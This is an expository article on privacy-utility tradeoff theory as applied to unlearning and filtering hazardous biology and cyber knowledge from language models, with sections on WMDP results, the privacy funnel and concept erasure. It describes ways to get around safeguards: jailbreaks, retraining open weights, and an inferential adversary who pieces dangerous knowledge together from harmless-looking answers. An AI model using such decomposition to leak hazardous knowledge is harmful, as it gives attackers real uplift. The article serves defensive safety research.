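# Privacy-utility tradeoff theory and the removal of hazardous capabilities from language models

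## Hazardous knowledge, usefulness and how information is measured

Privacy-utility tradeoff theory is a branch of information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. It studies how much useful data a publisher can release when part of that data must stay secret. A hospital that shares patient records with researchers faces this tradeoff because the details that make the records useful, such as age and medication, may also reveal a diagnosis that a patient wants to hide. The developer of a large language model has a similar problem, since it may want a model that can teach virology to students but cannot help anyone make a pathogen more dangerous, and the two abilities draw on some of the same facts.

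*Hazardous knowledge* means knowledge in a model that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. *Benign knowledge* is everything else the developer wants the model to keep, including legitimate science close to the hazard. The line between them is hard to draw. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sorted biology into three levels in *The WMDP Benchmark*: general facts that a model should keep, expert virology such as methods for reconstructing viruses, and direct instructions for weapons. They propose removing the middle level because they reason that the weapons instructions depend on it. Some of that middle level has considerable medical value, including the engineering of viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy.

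### Unlearning and data filtering

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. The developer supplies a *forget set*, with examples of the knowledge to remove, and a *retain set*, with examples of the knowledge to keep. Further training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in its original training. In RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, one term of the training objective pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text away from its original pattern, and another penalises any change in that activity on benign text. A coefficient on the second term lets the developer set how much preserving usefulness counts relative to removing hazardous knowledge.

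The older, privacy-focused definition of unlearning is stricter. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the forget set as a known subset of the training data, and unlearning as exact if the result has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on the remaining data. Hazardous knowledge fits this definition badly, because nobody can list all the documents from which a model learned a capability. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the goal by its results. The system should neither exhibit nor retain what the forget set demonstrates, and its performance on unrelated tasks should not change. Neither requirement covers benign virology, which is related to the target but not part of it.

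The usual choice of retain set leaves the same gap. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from research papers they had used to write their test questions. They also built a retain set of benign biology, but found that the method worked better when the retain set was quite different from the forget set, so they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) made the same choice more than two years later. Such a retain set protects general language ability but does little to protect the science closely related to the hazard.

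Data filtering means removing text about the hazard before training the model. The developer doesn't have to find the knowledge inside the weights, but must decide what counts as hazardous before paying for the training run. Li and colleagues point out that a user who can train the model further may also put the missing text back. In practice, filtering often targets other material. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the training text of Beam, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). It leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models. Researchers disagree about how much a filter aimed at weapons knowledge weakens a model's knowledge of neighbouring science.

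### WMDP and MMLU

Most experiments on removal measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, created by Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026), an unlearning paper, splits into 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Because publishing truly dangerous questions would defeat the purpose, the question writers aimed at precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about as well on this private set as on the public one, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks the more dangerous material in biology, but the comparison didn't cover cybersecurity or chemistry.

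Current open models answer most of the questions correctly. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results on all three subjects for four models, mostly from 2025, and Reflection AI tested newer models on chemistry.

| Model | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | Chemistry (%) | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 70.5 | 76.5 | Meta |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 61.4 | 73.3 | Meta |
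| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 69.0 | 65.9 | Meta |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 63.6 | 64.6 | Meta |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 78.2 | Reflection AI |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | 77.5 | Reflection AI |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 77.0 | Reflection AI |
| Beam | – | – | 62.4 | Reflection AI |

The two sets of chemistry scores are only roughly comparable because Meta let the models write out an answer, while Reflection AI compared the probabilities each model gave to the letters A to D. Meta's chemistry scores also have an uncertainty of four to five points either way.

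A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A high score is weaker evidence of danger because, as Li and colleagues themselves note, the model may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. A small trial by Reflection AI illustrates this. Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 50.5% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory troubleshooting, while human experts scored 21.1%. The company then gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, half of them with Beam and half with Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero on the experts' marking scheme. One participant earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points, so the trial can't be used to rank the two models, but it shows a wide gap between answering questions well and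 making a novice capable.

The standard measure of usefulness is MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. They estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, while the best version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%. By mid-2024, strong models had nearly reached the expert figure. This is less of a problem for unlearning research, which looks for a drop in score between the original and the altered model.

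An average score can hide large losses in individual subjects. With an early form of their method, Li and colleagues cut the WMDP biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But accuracy fell steeply on the MMLU questions in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the hazards. Studies of how much useful knowledge is lost in removal should therefore examine those subjects separately, though *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports errors in 57% of the virology questions examined, compared with an estimated 6.49% across the whole test.

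### Four quantities from information theory

Test scores are percentages, and the theorems about privacy deal in bits. The *entropy* of an unknown quantity X, written H(X), is the average uncertainty about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits.

*Mutual information*, I(X;Z), is the number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the uncertainty about X, on average:

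I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Z. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) works out the case where X is a fair coin toss and Z is a noisy copy of it. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, it carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Z are independent, which means nobody can learn anything about X from seeing Z.

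*KL divergence* compares two probability distributions. It is the extra average log-loss from predicting data of one distribution, P, with another, Q, where log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Predicting a fair coin as if it were the 90% coin adds 0.74 bits per toss to the lowest achievable log-loss. Predicting the 90% coin as if it were fair adds 0.53 bits, so KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Developers train language models by reducing log-loss on text, which makes KL divergence a natural measure of the damage that removal does to a model's predictions.

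The *data-processing inequality* is the rule that processing cannot add information. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). For example, if the noisy copy of the coin toss is copied again with another 10% chance of error, the second copy is wrong 18% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits about the original toss. No processing of the first copy could raise its 0.53 bits unless it drew on another source.

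### From a secret to a hazardous capability

In the standard privacy problem, a publisher holds data that correlates with a secret and releases something computed from that data. *Leakage* is the mutual information between the secret and the release, and *utility* is the useful information the release preserves. To apply this to a language model, let A stand for the hazardous facts, B for the benign matters the developer wants the model to cover, and Z for the model. Leakage is then I(A;Z) and utility is I(B;Z). *Perfect erasure* means I(A;Z) = 0. The *privacy funnel* is the smallest leakage possible for each required level of utility.

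The problem is hard because A and B are related. If they were independent, a developer could in principle keep all of B and drop all of A. Suppose instead that A is the answer to a hazardous yes-or-no question and B is the answer to a benign one. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the two agree 90% of the time. A model that reveals B completely then leaks 0.53 bits about A, even if its training text never mentioned A. This entanglement is in the subject matter and exists before anyone trains a model. Whether a model also stores the two kinds of knowledge in the same internal patterns is a separate question.

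By the data-processing inequality, a model cannot contain more information about A than its training text does, provided that no information about A enters from another source. This bound is what makes filtering appealing. But it concerns all the information about A in the text, including whatever a reader could infer from passages about B, so a filter that deletes only explicit discussion of the hazard may leave some of that information behind. The bound also does not cover information that a model retrieves with a web search tool.

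The probabilities in this mapping describe a user's uncertainty about scientific facts. The facts themselves are fixed, since a mutation either makes a virus spread more easily or does not. A novice who finds four candidate mutations equally plausible gains 2 bits of information by learning which is right. A specialist who already knows the answer gains nothing, so the same model leaks nothing to that person. Any figure for leakage therefore depends on the kind of user assumed. A developer worried about novices would compute a different figure from one worried about state laboratories, even if the model's weights were identical.

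On this reading, WMDP scores convert roughly into bits. Suppose a user thinks all four options of a question are equally likely and cannot tell which questions the model gets right. At GLM-5.3's 78.2% accuracy, the model's choice of letter gives this user at least 0.90 of the 2 bits. At 25% accuracy, the guaranteed minimum is zero, though the actual amount can be higher. For example, a model that reliably avoided the right answer would score below 25%, but the user could still learn something by ruling out its choice.

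### What the developer releases

Z can stand for a model's outputs, its activations or its weights, and removal can succeed for one of these and fail for another.

A customer using a company's website or programming interface receives the model's outputs, which are text and sometimes the probabilities behind it. Li and colleagues treat this access as the main threat for closed models, so they measure the accuracy of answers. Leakage still depends on which prompts the user may send, because a model that refuses a plain request may comply with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal.

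A model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, may contain information that the answer doesn't reveal. To check, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct option from the activations. They used half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing. After unlearning, the probe did only slightly better than chance. This is evidence that the activations didn't hold the answers in a form a simple classifier could read, although a more elaborate probe might have found more.

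With the weights in hand, a person can read every activation, switch off safeguards and train the model further. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning on WMDP does not address users who retrain an open model to recover the lost knowledge. For prompts that the user picks without already knowing A, the activations come from the weights and the outputs come from the activations, so the data-processing inequality puts the three in order:

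I(A; outputs) ≤ I(A; activations) ≤ I(A; weights)

In a test by Reflection AI, Beam refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate among 13 open models. Refusal training limits what an ordinary user sees, but the refusals are no evidence that the knowledge is missing from the weights, which anyone can download. Xu and colleagues call this kind of training behavioural suppression and distinguish it from removal. *Residual knowledge* is the information about the forget set that remains in a model after unlearning, and it is the quantity that matters for an open-weight model.

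Researchers can draw three different conclusions from this mapping. One is that hazardous and benign knowledge overlap in subject matter, so any method that removes the hazardous knowledge thoroughly must also remove some useful capability. Another is that the hazardous part is small and separable enough for a developer to leave it out with little loss of usefulness. The third is that mutual information is the wrong measure because it ignores how hard a bit is to extract and how much harm it enables, so limits proved in bits may not apply to real models.

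## What the privacy funnel proves about removing information

The view that thoroughly removing hazardous capabilities must also remove some useful ones rests on theorems about publishing data that correlates with a secret. These theorems place no limit on the publisher's computing power and assume that the publisher knows every relevant probability. A limit proved under these assumptions therefore holds for any possible removal method. A proof that a successful scheme exists is less useful, because the scheme may be impossible to build in practice.

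### From Yamamoto's problem to the funnel

Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, trace the problem to Yamamoto's 1983 work. Yamamoto measured utility by how far the published data differs from the original, and privacy by equivocation, the uncertainty about the secret that remains after someone sees the release. Sankar and colleagues later extended this model to databases. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, then used mutual information to measure both utility and privacy, and named the resulting tradeoff the privacy funnel. Asoodeh and colleagues independently studied the same tradeoff using a *rate-privacy function*, which gives the largest utility for a fixed leakage, whereas the funnel gives the smallest leakage for a fixed utility.

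In the privacy funnel, the legitimate recipient is also the possible adversary, whereas in cryptography the sender wants to inform one person and keep out an eavesdropper. The funnel fits language models well, at least while every user gets the same model, because a student asking about viruses and a person planning an attack query the same weights.

As before, A stands for the hazardous facts and Z for the model. Let X stand for everything in the developer's data. The developer makes Z from X alone, so Z can depend on A only through X. For each required utility u, the funnel is

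ε(u) = min I(Z;A) subject to I(Z;X) ≥ u

where the minimum runs over all ways of turning X into Z, including random ones. A developer who releases nothing leaks nothing, so ε(0) = 0. One who releases everything has utility H(X) and leaks I(A;X). Between these ends the curve is convex, which means that the first bits of utility cost the least leakage and the last bits cost the most.

Finding the exact curve is hard even when all the probabilities are known. Makhdoumi and colleagues wrote an algorithm and tried it on US census data. It starts by releasing X unchanged, then repeatedly merges two values of the release, choosing the pair whose merger reduces leakage most while utility stays above the requirement. Choosing the best merger at each step may not give the best final result. Nobody could write down the joint distribution of everything a language model might learn, so bounds that depend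 on a few entropies are more useful here than the curve itself.

The funnel is related to the better-known information bottleneck, which compresses data while keeping as much information as possible about one chosen variable. In *Bottleneck Problems*, Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) plot every possible release as a point, with I(Z;X) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;A) on the vertical axis. The points fill a convex region whose upper edge is the bottleneck and whose lower edge is the funnel.

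### Why log-loss leads to mutual information

Makhdoumi and colleagues derived mutual information from a model of an adversary who holds a belief about A, expressed as a probability for each possible value, and incurs a loss when that belief is poor. Leakage is the average amount by which seeing Z lowers the adversary's loss. Under log-loss, the best belief before seeing Z is the true distribution of A, and its expected loss is H(A). After seeing Z, the best belief has an average loss of H(A|Z), so the leakage is H(A) − H(A|Z), which equals I(A;Z).

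The novice from the previous section, who finds four candidate mutations equally plausible, has a log-loss of 2 bits. A release that rules out two of them lowers the log-loss to 1 bit, so it leaks 1 bit. Utility is also measured by log-loss. A recipient who reconstructs X from Z has an average log-loss of H(X|Z), and capping that loss at D is the same as requiring I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) − D.

An adversary may care about something other than log-loss, such as the chance of guessing right. Makhdoumi and colleagues show that for any loss function with values between −L and L, the adversary's average gain is at most 2√2 · L · √I(A;Z), with the information measured in natural-log units (1 bit is 0.69 of them). The square root makes this bound weak when leakage is small. With L = 1 and a leakage of 0.01 bits, the bound allows the chance of a correct guess to rise by up to 24 percentage points, but the true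 maximum is about 6 points if A is a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

Larger secrets get more protection. This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result that Asoodeh and colleagues use to link an adversary's remaining uncertainty about the secret to the chance of a wrong guess. If the secret A has 1,024 equally likely values (10 bits) and the release leaks 1 bit, the adversary's best guess is still wrong at least 80% of the time.

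Log-loss also has advantages for prediction in general. Zaidi and colleagues report Painsky and Wornell's result that, for yes-or-no predictions, lowering log-loss also lowers an upper bound on every other loss function that is smooth and convex and rewards honest probabilities. Zaidi's group adds that the use of mutual information in machine learning still lacks a complete justification, and critics of the funnel's relevance to language models use this in their argument.

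### Two bounds on the funnel

Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, proved that the funnel lies between two simple limits:

max{0, u − H(X|A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A;X) / H(X)

The lower limit comes from the chain rule for mutual information. What Z reveals about A and X together equals what it reveals about A, plus what it adds about X for someone who already knows A. Because the developer made Z from X alone, Z carries no information about A beyond what it carries about X. The total is therefore just I(Z;X):

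I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

The last term cannot exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains given A. So a release with utility u must leak at least u − H(X|A).

The developer can reach the upper limit by tossing a biased coin, releasing X in full with probability p and a blank otherwise. Utility is then p · H(X) and leakage is p · I(A;X). Setting p = u/H(X) gives exactly the required utility and a leakage equal to the upper limit. This scheme is always available, but a more carefully designed one can often leak less at the same utility.

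Suppose X holds 100 bits, 20 of which are information about A. The least a release can leak about A is between 10 and 18 bits if it keeps 90 bits of X, and between 0 and 16 bits if it keeps 80.

If X consists of many similar and independent topics, deleting a random share of them has the same average effect as the coin toss. A removal method that only matches the upper limit therefore does no better than deleting knowledge at random, so the limit is a sensible minimum standard. The coin toss also shows that average leakage can be misleading. At p = 0.5, the average in this example is 10 bits, but the recipient gets all 20 half the time.

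Calmon and colleagues give cases where each limit is exact. If X consists of the secret A and a second part W that is independent of it, the developer can release W alone. This leaks nothing and keeps all H(X|A) bits. Each further bit of utility leaks one bit about A, so the funnel follows its lower limit. If A fully determines X, every bit about X is also a bit about A, however the developer releases it. Then ε(u) = u, and the funnel follows its upper limit. The same mathematics covers both cases, so how much utility the developer must give up to remove the secret depends on the subject matter.

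### The benign information that removal must take

Utility in the funnel counts information about X as a whole, and X includes the hazardous facts. Part of the loss is therefore exactly what the developer wants. To measure the unwanted part, let B stand again for the benign matters the model should cover. The chain rule gives

I(Z;B) ≤ I(Z;A,B) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;B|A) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(B|A)

The first step holds because a release contains at least as much information about A and B together as about B alone. The last step holds because nobody can gain more information about B than their remaining uncertainty about it. Asoodeh and colleagues use this inequality for a publisher who sees only B, but the derivation here makes no assumption about how the developer produced Z, so it covers unlearning, filtering and any other method.

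Subtracting both sides from H(B) turns the inequality into a statement about loss:

H(B) − I(Z;B) ≥ I(A;B) − I(Z;A)

The left side is the benign information missing from the model. It is at least the overlap between the hazardous and benign subjects minus the leakage the developer accepts. At zero leakage, the model must lack at least I(A;B) bits about B. This overlap is a property of the subjects themselves, so a better architecture or training method cannot reduce it.

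The loss that the inequality guarantees is never larger than the hazardous knowledge itself, measured in bits, because I(A;B) cannot exceed H(A). If the dangerous facts amount to a thousand bits, the inequality cannot guarantee a benign loss of more than a thousand bits, however large B is. When the permitted leakage exceeds the overlap, the right side is negative and the inequality is trivially true.

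The left side measures the distance from complete knowledge of B, which no real model has. If the overlap is 0.53 bits and the original model already lacked 0.30 bits about B, reaching zero leakage need only remove another 0.23 bits. Removal may therefore take less from a weak model than from a strong one, because the weak model knew less about B to begin with.

### Two correlated bits

The simplest interesting case is the pair of evenly balanced yes-or-no questions from the previous section, whose answers A and B agree 90% of the time. Their mutual information I(A;B) is 0.531 bits, so H(B|A) is 0.469 bits. At zero leakage, the inequality allows a release to carry up to 0.469 bits about B.

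No release achieves that. The best scheme for a publisher who sees both answers works like this:

1. If A and B disagree, reveal B.
2. If they agree, reveal B one time in nine.
3. Otherwise, report only that the two answers are the same.

The publisher then announces "B is no" 10% of the time, "B is yes" 10% of the time, and "the same" 80% of the time. These frequencies are identical whether A is yes or no, so the message reveals nothing about A. The recipient gains a full bit about B in the 20% of cases where the publisher reveals it, and nothing in the other 80%, because "yes to both" and "no to both" are equally likely. On average, the recipient learns 0.2 bits about B.

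Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, show that solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, gives the best release at zero leakage. For this pair the best release carries 0.2 bits, so the scheme above is optimal. It cannot release more because A and B rarely disagree. After hearing "B is no", the recipient must still find both values of A equally likely, so half of those announcements must come from cases where A is yes and B is no, which make up only 5% of the total.

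A publisher who sees only B cannot release any information about B without leaking some about A. If a message leaves the recipient with probability q that B is yes, the probability that A is yes becomes 0.1 + 0.8q, so any message that changes q also changes the probability for A. Asoodeh and colleagues prove that leakage is unavoidable for every two-valued B that correlates with the secret. They also show that the coin-toss scheme is optimal for a symmetric pair like this one, so each bit released about B leaks at least 0.531 bits about A.

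The table compares, in bits, what the inequality allows with what the two publishers can achieve. In the rows that allow some leakage, the column for the publisher who sees both answers assumes a mixture that sometimes reveals B outright and otherwise follows the scheme above. A better scheme may exist for those rows.

| Leakage allowed | Limit from the inequality | Publisher sees A and B | Publisher sees only B |
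|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.469 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.100 | 0.569 | 0.351 | 0.188 |
| 0.250 | 0.719 | 0.577 | 0.471 |
| 0.531 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At zero leakage, the inequality guarantees a loss of at least 0.531 bits about B. The actual loss is 0.8 bits for a publisher who sees both answers and the full bit for one who sees only B. The inequality can prove that some loss is unavoidable, but it gives only an upper limit on how much information survives, and the actual amount may be far less. I(A;B) is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much information removal will lose.

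*Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) proves that a publisher who sees both the secret and the useful data does at least as well as one who sees only the useful data. It also identifies the condition under which seeing the secret adds nothing, which is that all the information the two share is a component that a reader could extract from either one alone. Rassouli and Gündüz add that a publisher who sees both can always release some useful information without leaking anything about the secret, unless the secret completely determines the useful data.

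They also work out the case where A and B are numbers that follow a joint bell-curve distribution with correlation ρ. A publisher who sees only B can again keep no information about B. One who sees both can subtract from B the part that A predicts and release the remainder, which carries −log₂ ρ bits about B, or 1 bit at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9.

This suggests that model developers can better decide what to keep if they have the hazardous material at hand. A forget set provides some of this material. A developer who edits benign text without knowing which dangerous facts could be inferred from it is more like the publisher who sees only B.

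### When perfect erasure can keep anything

In the two-bit example, a publisher who sees only B fails because B has too few values. Suppose instead that the publisher's data X has three equally likely values, for which the chance of A being yes is 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. The publisher can then announce whether X has the middle value or one of the outer two. The chance that A is yes is 50% either way, so the announcement leaks nothing about A, and it carries 0.92 bits about X. This is the best release that leaks nothing about A, but it also falls short of the chain-rule limit H(X|A), which is 1.23 bits.

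The trick works because a mixture of the outer values gives the same odds on A as the middle value. Asoodeh and colleagues call the general condition *weak independence*. Each value of X gives a list of probabilities for the values of A. If any of these lists is a weighted combination of the others, a release can keep some information about X without revealing anything about A. Otherwise, removing all information about A also removes all information about X.

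Calmon and colleagues express the same condition with *principal inertia components*. The largest component is the squared correlation between a score computed from X and a score computed from A, with the two scores chosen to correlate as strongly as possible. Each later component is found the same way, using only scores that are uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. In *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees*, Wang, Vo and colleagues (2017) interpret the components as a breakdown of how accurately an observer can estimate functions of a hidden variable.

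A release can hide A completely and still keep some information about X if and only if the smallest component is zero or X has more possible values than A. In either case, there is a score that varies with X but has the same average for every value of A. Calmon and colleagues' proof uses this score to set the bias of a coin, then releases the result of the toss. In the three-value example, the coin comes up heads 75% of the time for the outer values and never for the middle one. This keeps 0.46 bits, half of what the plain announcement keeps, so the proof shows that a release exists but doesn't find the best one.

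A developer's data has far more possible values than any list of hazardous facts, so the condition is easy to meet in principle. But meeting it guarantees only that some information survives, however little.

Calmon and colleagues also show that with many independent copies of A and X, a publisher can release a small amount of information while making the ratio of leakage to utility as low as desired. This result is less encouraging than it looks, because mutual information gives every bit equal weight, however useful it is. Suppose a publisher sees only the benign answers in ten independent copies of the two-bit pair. Announcing whether the number of yes answers is even or odd gives 1 bit of information about these answers and leaks less than 0.01 bits about the hazardous ones, but the recipient still can't answer any of the ten benign questions.

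### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) applies these results to *representations*, the lists of numbers a model uses to encode a word or a text. Concept erasure means changing representations so that they no longer reveal some attribute, such as a writer's gender. An employer might erase gender before training a system to screen job applications. The goal is to keep as much other information as possible, because the person doing the erasing doesn't know what the recipient will use the representations for.

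The paper assumes that the erasure function takes only the representation X as input. It also assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, before and after erasure, and finitely many values of the concept A, with more representations than values of A. Finally, it assumes that no representation occurs under two different values of A, so X always determines A.

The last assumption is the strongest. Under it, H(X|A) equals H(X) − H(A), so perfect erasure must remove at least the H(A) bits that the concept takes up. The assumption may be tolerable for the gender of a word, but it fits hazardous knowledge poorly, because the same passage on viral vectors can help both a gene therapist and an attacker. The limit I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A) at zero leakage holds without this assumption, but the paper's construction relies on it.

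If there are four equally likely representations, two in each of two groups, the erasure function can map the first member of each group to one output and the second member of each group to another. The output then shows whether the representation was first or second in its group, but not which group it came from. This keeps 1 of the 2 bits, the limit set by H(X|A). The same method reaches the limit whenever the groups have the same set of probabilities, possibly in a different order.

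If the probabilities differ between groups, the function has to randomise. It maps every group to the same output distribution Q, using a *coupling* for each group, which is a joint distribution whose margins are that group's distribution and Q. The best coupling is the one with the lowest entropy, because it preserves the most information about the original representation. Finding it exactly is computationally intractable in general, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits. For example, if one of two equally common groups splits 50–50 between its two representations, the other splits 75–25, and Q is the 50–50 split, the function keeps 0.66 bits, against a limit of 0.91. The paper tries each group's own distribution as Q, along with candidates from a search procedure, and leaves open which Q is best.

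The funnel's upper limit is the leakage that random release achieves at a given utility. The paper mistakenly describes it as the minimum leakage for that utility, but the true minimum can be lower, as the paper's own construction for equal groups shows. This error matters for anyone who permits some leakage.

A more serious issue is that the paper measures utility as information about all of X. Let X be the pair of correlated answers A and B, where B answers the benign question. An erasure function of this kind would output whether the two answers agree. This output is independent of A and carries 0.469 bits about X, the maximum possible. But B is equally likely to be yes or no whether or not the answers agree, so the output carries no information about B. Erasure can therefore be optimal by the paper's measure and useless for the benign question. For hazardous capabilities, the relevant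 measure of utility is I(Z;B), the information that the output Z carries about B.

### Linear erasure and the experiments

Much of the earlier work on concept erasure had a more modest goal, linear erasure, which protects only against a *linear reader*. Such a reader predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, with the weights chosen to minimise log-loss or a similar measure of error. Belrose and colleagues showed that this protection is complete only if all groups have the same average representation. Their method, LEACE, meets that condition, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes it as optimal for the purpose.

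A representation can reveal an attribute completely even if its average is the same for every value of the attribute. Suppose A is equally likely to be yes or no, and the representation Z is 2 or −2 when A is yes and 1 or −1 when A is no, with both signs equally likely. Z averages zero in both groups, so a linear probe minimizes its loss by giving Z no weight and always putting the chance of yes at 50%. A hand-set threshold of 1.5 would be right 75% of the time. A probe that uses only the absolute value of Z recovers A every time, so I(A;Z) is still the full bit, and the failure of a linear probe is weak evidence that A has been erased.

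The 2025 paper compares its functions with LEACE and several other methods. In tests on artificial three-dimensional data, LEACE and another linear method kept much of the original information but left the concept easy to recover. Two nonlinear methods hid the concept well but lost much of the utility, because their outputs collapsed into a small region. The new functions leaked no measurable information about the concept. They reached the H(X|A) limit when the groups had equal distributions and fell short of it otherwise, as the theory predicts. The leakage figures come from classifiers trained to recover the concept, so they are lower bounds on the true leakage, and a stronger classifier could find more.

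For a realistic test, the paper used what it calls GPT-4 representations. These come from text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns a text into 3,072 numbers, rather than from GPT-4's internal activity. The task was to erase references to religion from online comments and then train a classifier to score each comment's toxicity. The new functions left much less information about religion than the other methods did, and lost about as much utility as the nonlinear ones. They also gave the best balance between accurate scores and scores that did not vary with religion. Tests on erasing gender from word representations gave similar results.

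These results are useful for fairness, but they fall short of removing a weapons capability. The functions require an estimate of how representations are distributed within each group, which is difficult to obtain in thousands of dimensions even for one attribute with a few values. Hazardous knowledge consists of many facts, and nobody has specified their probabilities. The functions also act on representations after a model has computed them and leave its weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can skip the erasure step.

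## The case that some loss of useful capability is unavoidable

If a model keeps every benign fact that bears on a hazardous question, anyone who uses the model can combine those facts to narrow down the hazardous answer. A developer who wants to hide the answer must therefore remove or blur some of them. This argument doesn't depend on any particular algorithm. By the funnel inequality, the minimum loss is the overlap I(A;B) minus the leakage the developer accepts.

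The history of published data supports the argument. Publishers expected that deleting names from a dataset would hide the people in it, until researchers identified individuals by combining the remaining details. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that blocking a language model's openly dangerous responses has the same weakness, because a user can piece together dangerous knowledge from responses that pass the filter. They propose *information censorship*, which limits how much anyone can infer from the responses.

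### Counting only dangerous beliefs

Safety tests usually check whether a model produced a forbidden response. Glukhov and colleagues consider an *inferential adversary*, who wants the answer to a malicious question and doesn't mind if every response looks harmless. The adversary succeeds to the extent that the responses increase their confidence in a dangerous answer.

Let A be the answer to the malicious question and Z the model's response. The *expected impermissible information leakage* is

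I_d(A;Z) = E[ Σ p(a|Z) log₂ (p(a|Z) / p(a)) ]

where the sum runs over the dangerous answers only. Here p(a) is the user's belief in answer a before the response, p(a|Z) is the belief afterwards, and E is the average over possible responses. A sum over all answers would give the mutual information I(A;Z), so mutual information splits into this dangerous part and a harmless part, I_h(A;Z).

Suppose a user finds four answers equally likely and only one of them is dangerous. A response that makes the user certain of the dangerous answer contributes 2 bits to both measures, while one that makes the user certain of a harmless answer contributes 2 bits to the mutual information but nothing to the measure that counts only dangerous answers. Glukhov and colleagues prefer this narrower measure because a provider has no reason to stop a would-be attacker from becoming confident in a harmless answer.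 Their measure also gives more weight to strong beliefs. A rise from 10% to 90% contributes 2.85 bits, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, which is also ninefold, contributes only 0.03 bits.

Under the narrower measure, a provider can sometimes release harmless information without any dangerous leakage. In the four-answer example, the model could state the true answer whenever it is harmless, and otherwise state one of the three harmless answers at random. After any response, the chance that the dangerous answer is true remains 25%, even for a user who knows this rule. The dangerous leakage is therefore zero, but the response still carries 1.19 bits of harmless information.

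### Leakage over many questions

A user can ask many questions, perhaps in separate sessions that the provider cannot connect. Information censorship therefore limits the dangerous leakage of each response to δ bits, for every prompt and every adversary the provider considers. For k questions, Glukhov and colleagues give the composition bound

total leakage ≤ kδ + dependence between responses

The dependence term measures how closely the responses are related once the true answer is fixed. If the responses are independent given the true answer, the term is zero, and a provider that wants to leak at most 0.1 bits over 100 questions would limit each response to 0.001 bits.

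However, the bound fails for the measure the paper uses. In the four-answer example, suppose the user asks the same question twice and the model picks its random harmless answer afresh each time. If the two responses differ, the user knows that the dangerous answer is true. Each response alone has zero dangerous leakage, and the two are independent given the truth, so the bound implies that the pair leaks nothing, but the pair leaks 0.22 bits. The error is in the last step of the proof, which sums over all answers instead of only the dangerous ones.

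The same bound does hold for ordinary mutual information. A provider that needs a guarantee over many questions can therefore limit everything the responses reveal about A, including the harmless part, but this leaves less information for benign users. The concern about many questions is also practical, since Glukhov and colleagues report an experiment in which harmless-looking answers added up to hazardous knowledge.

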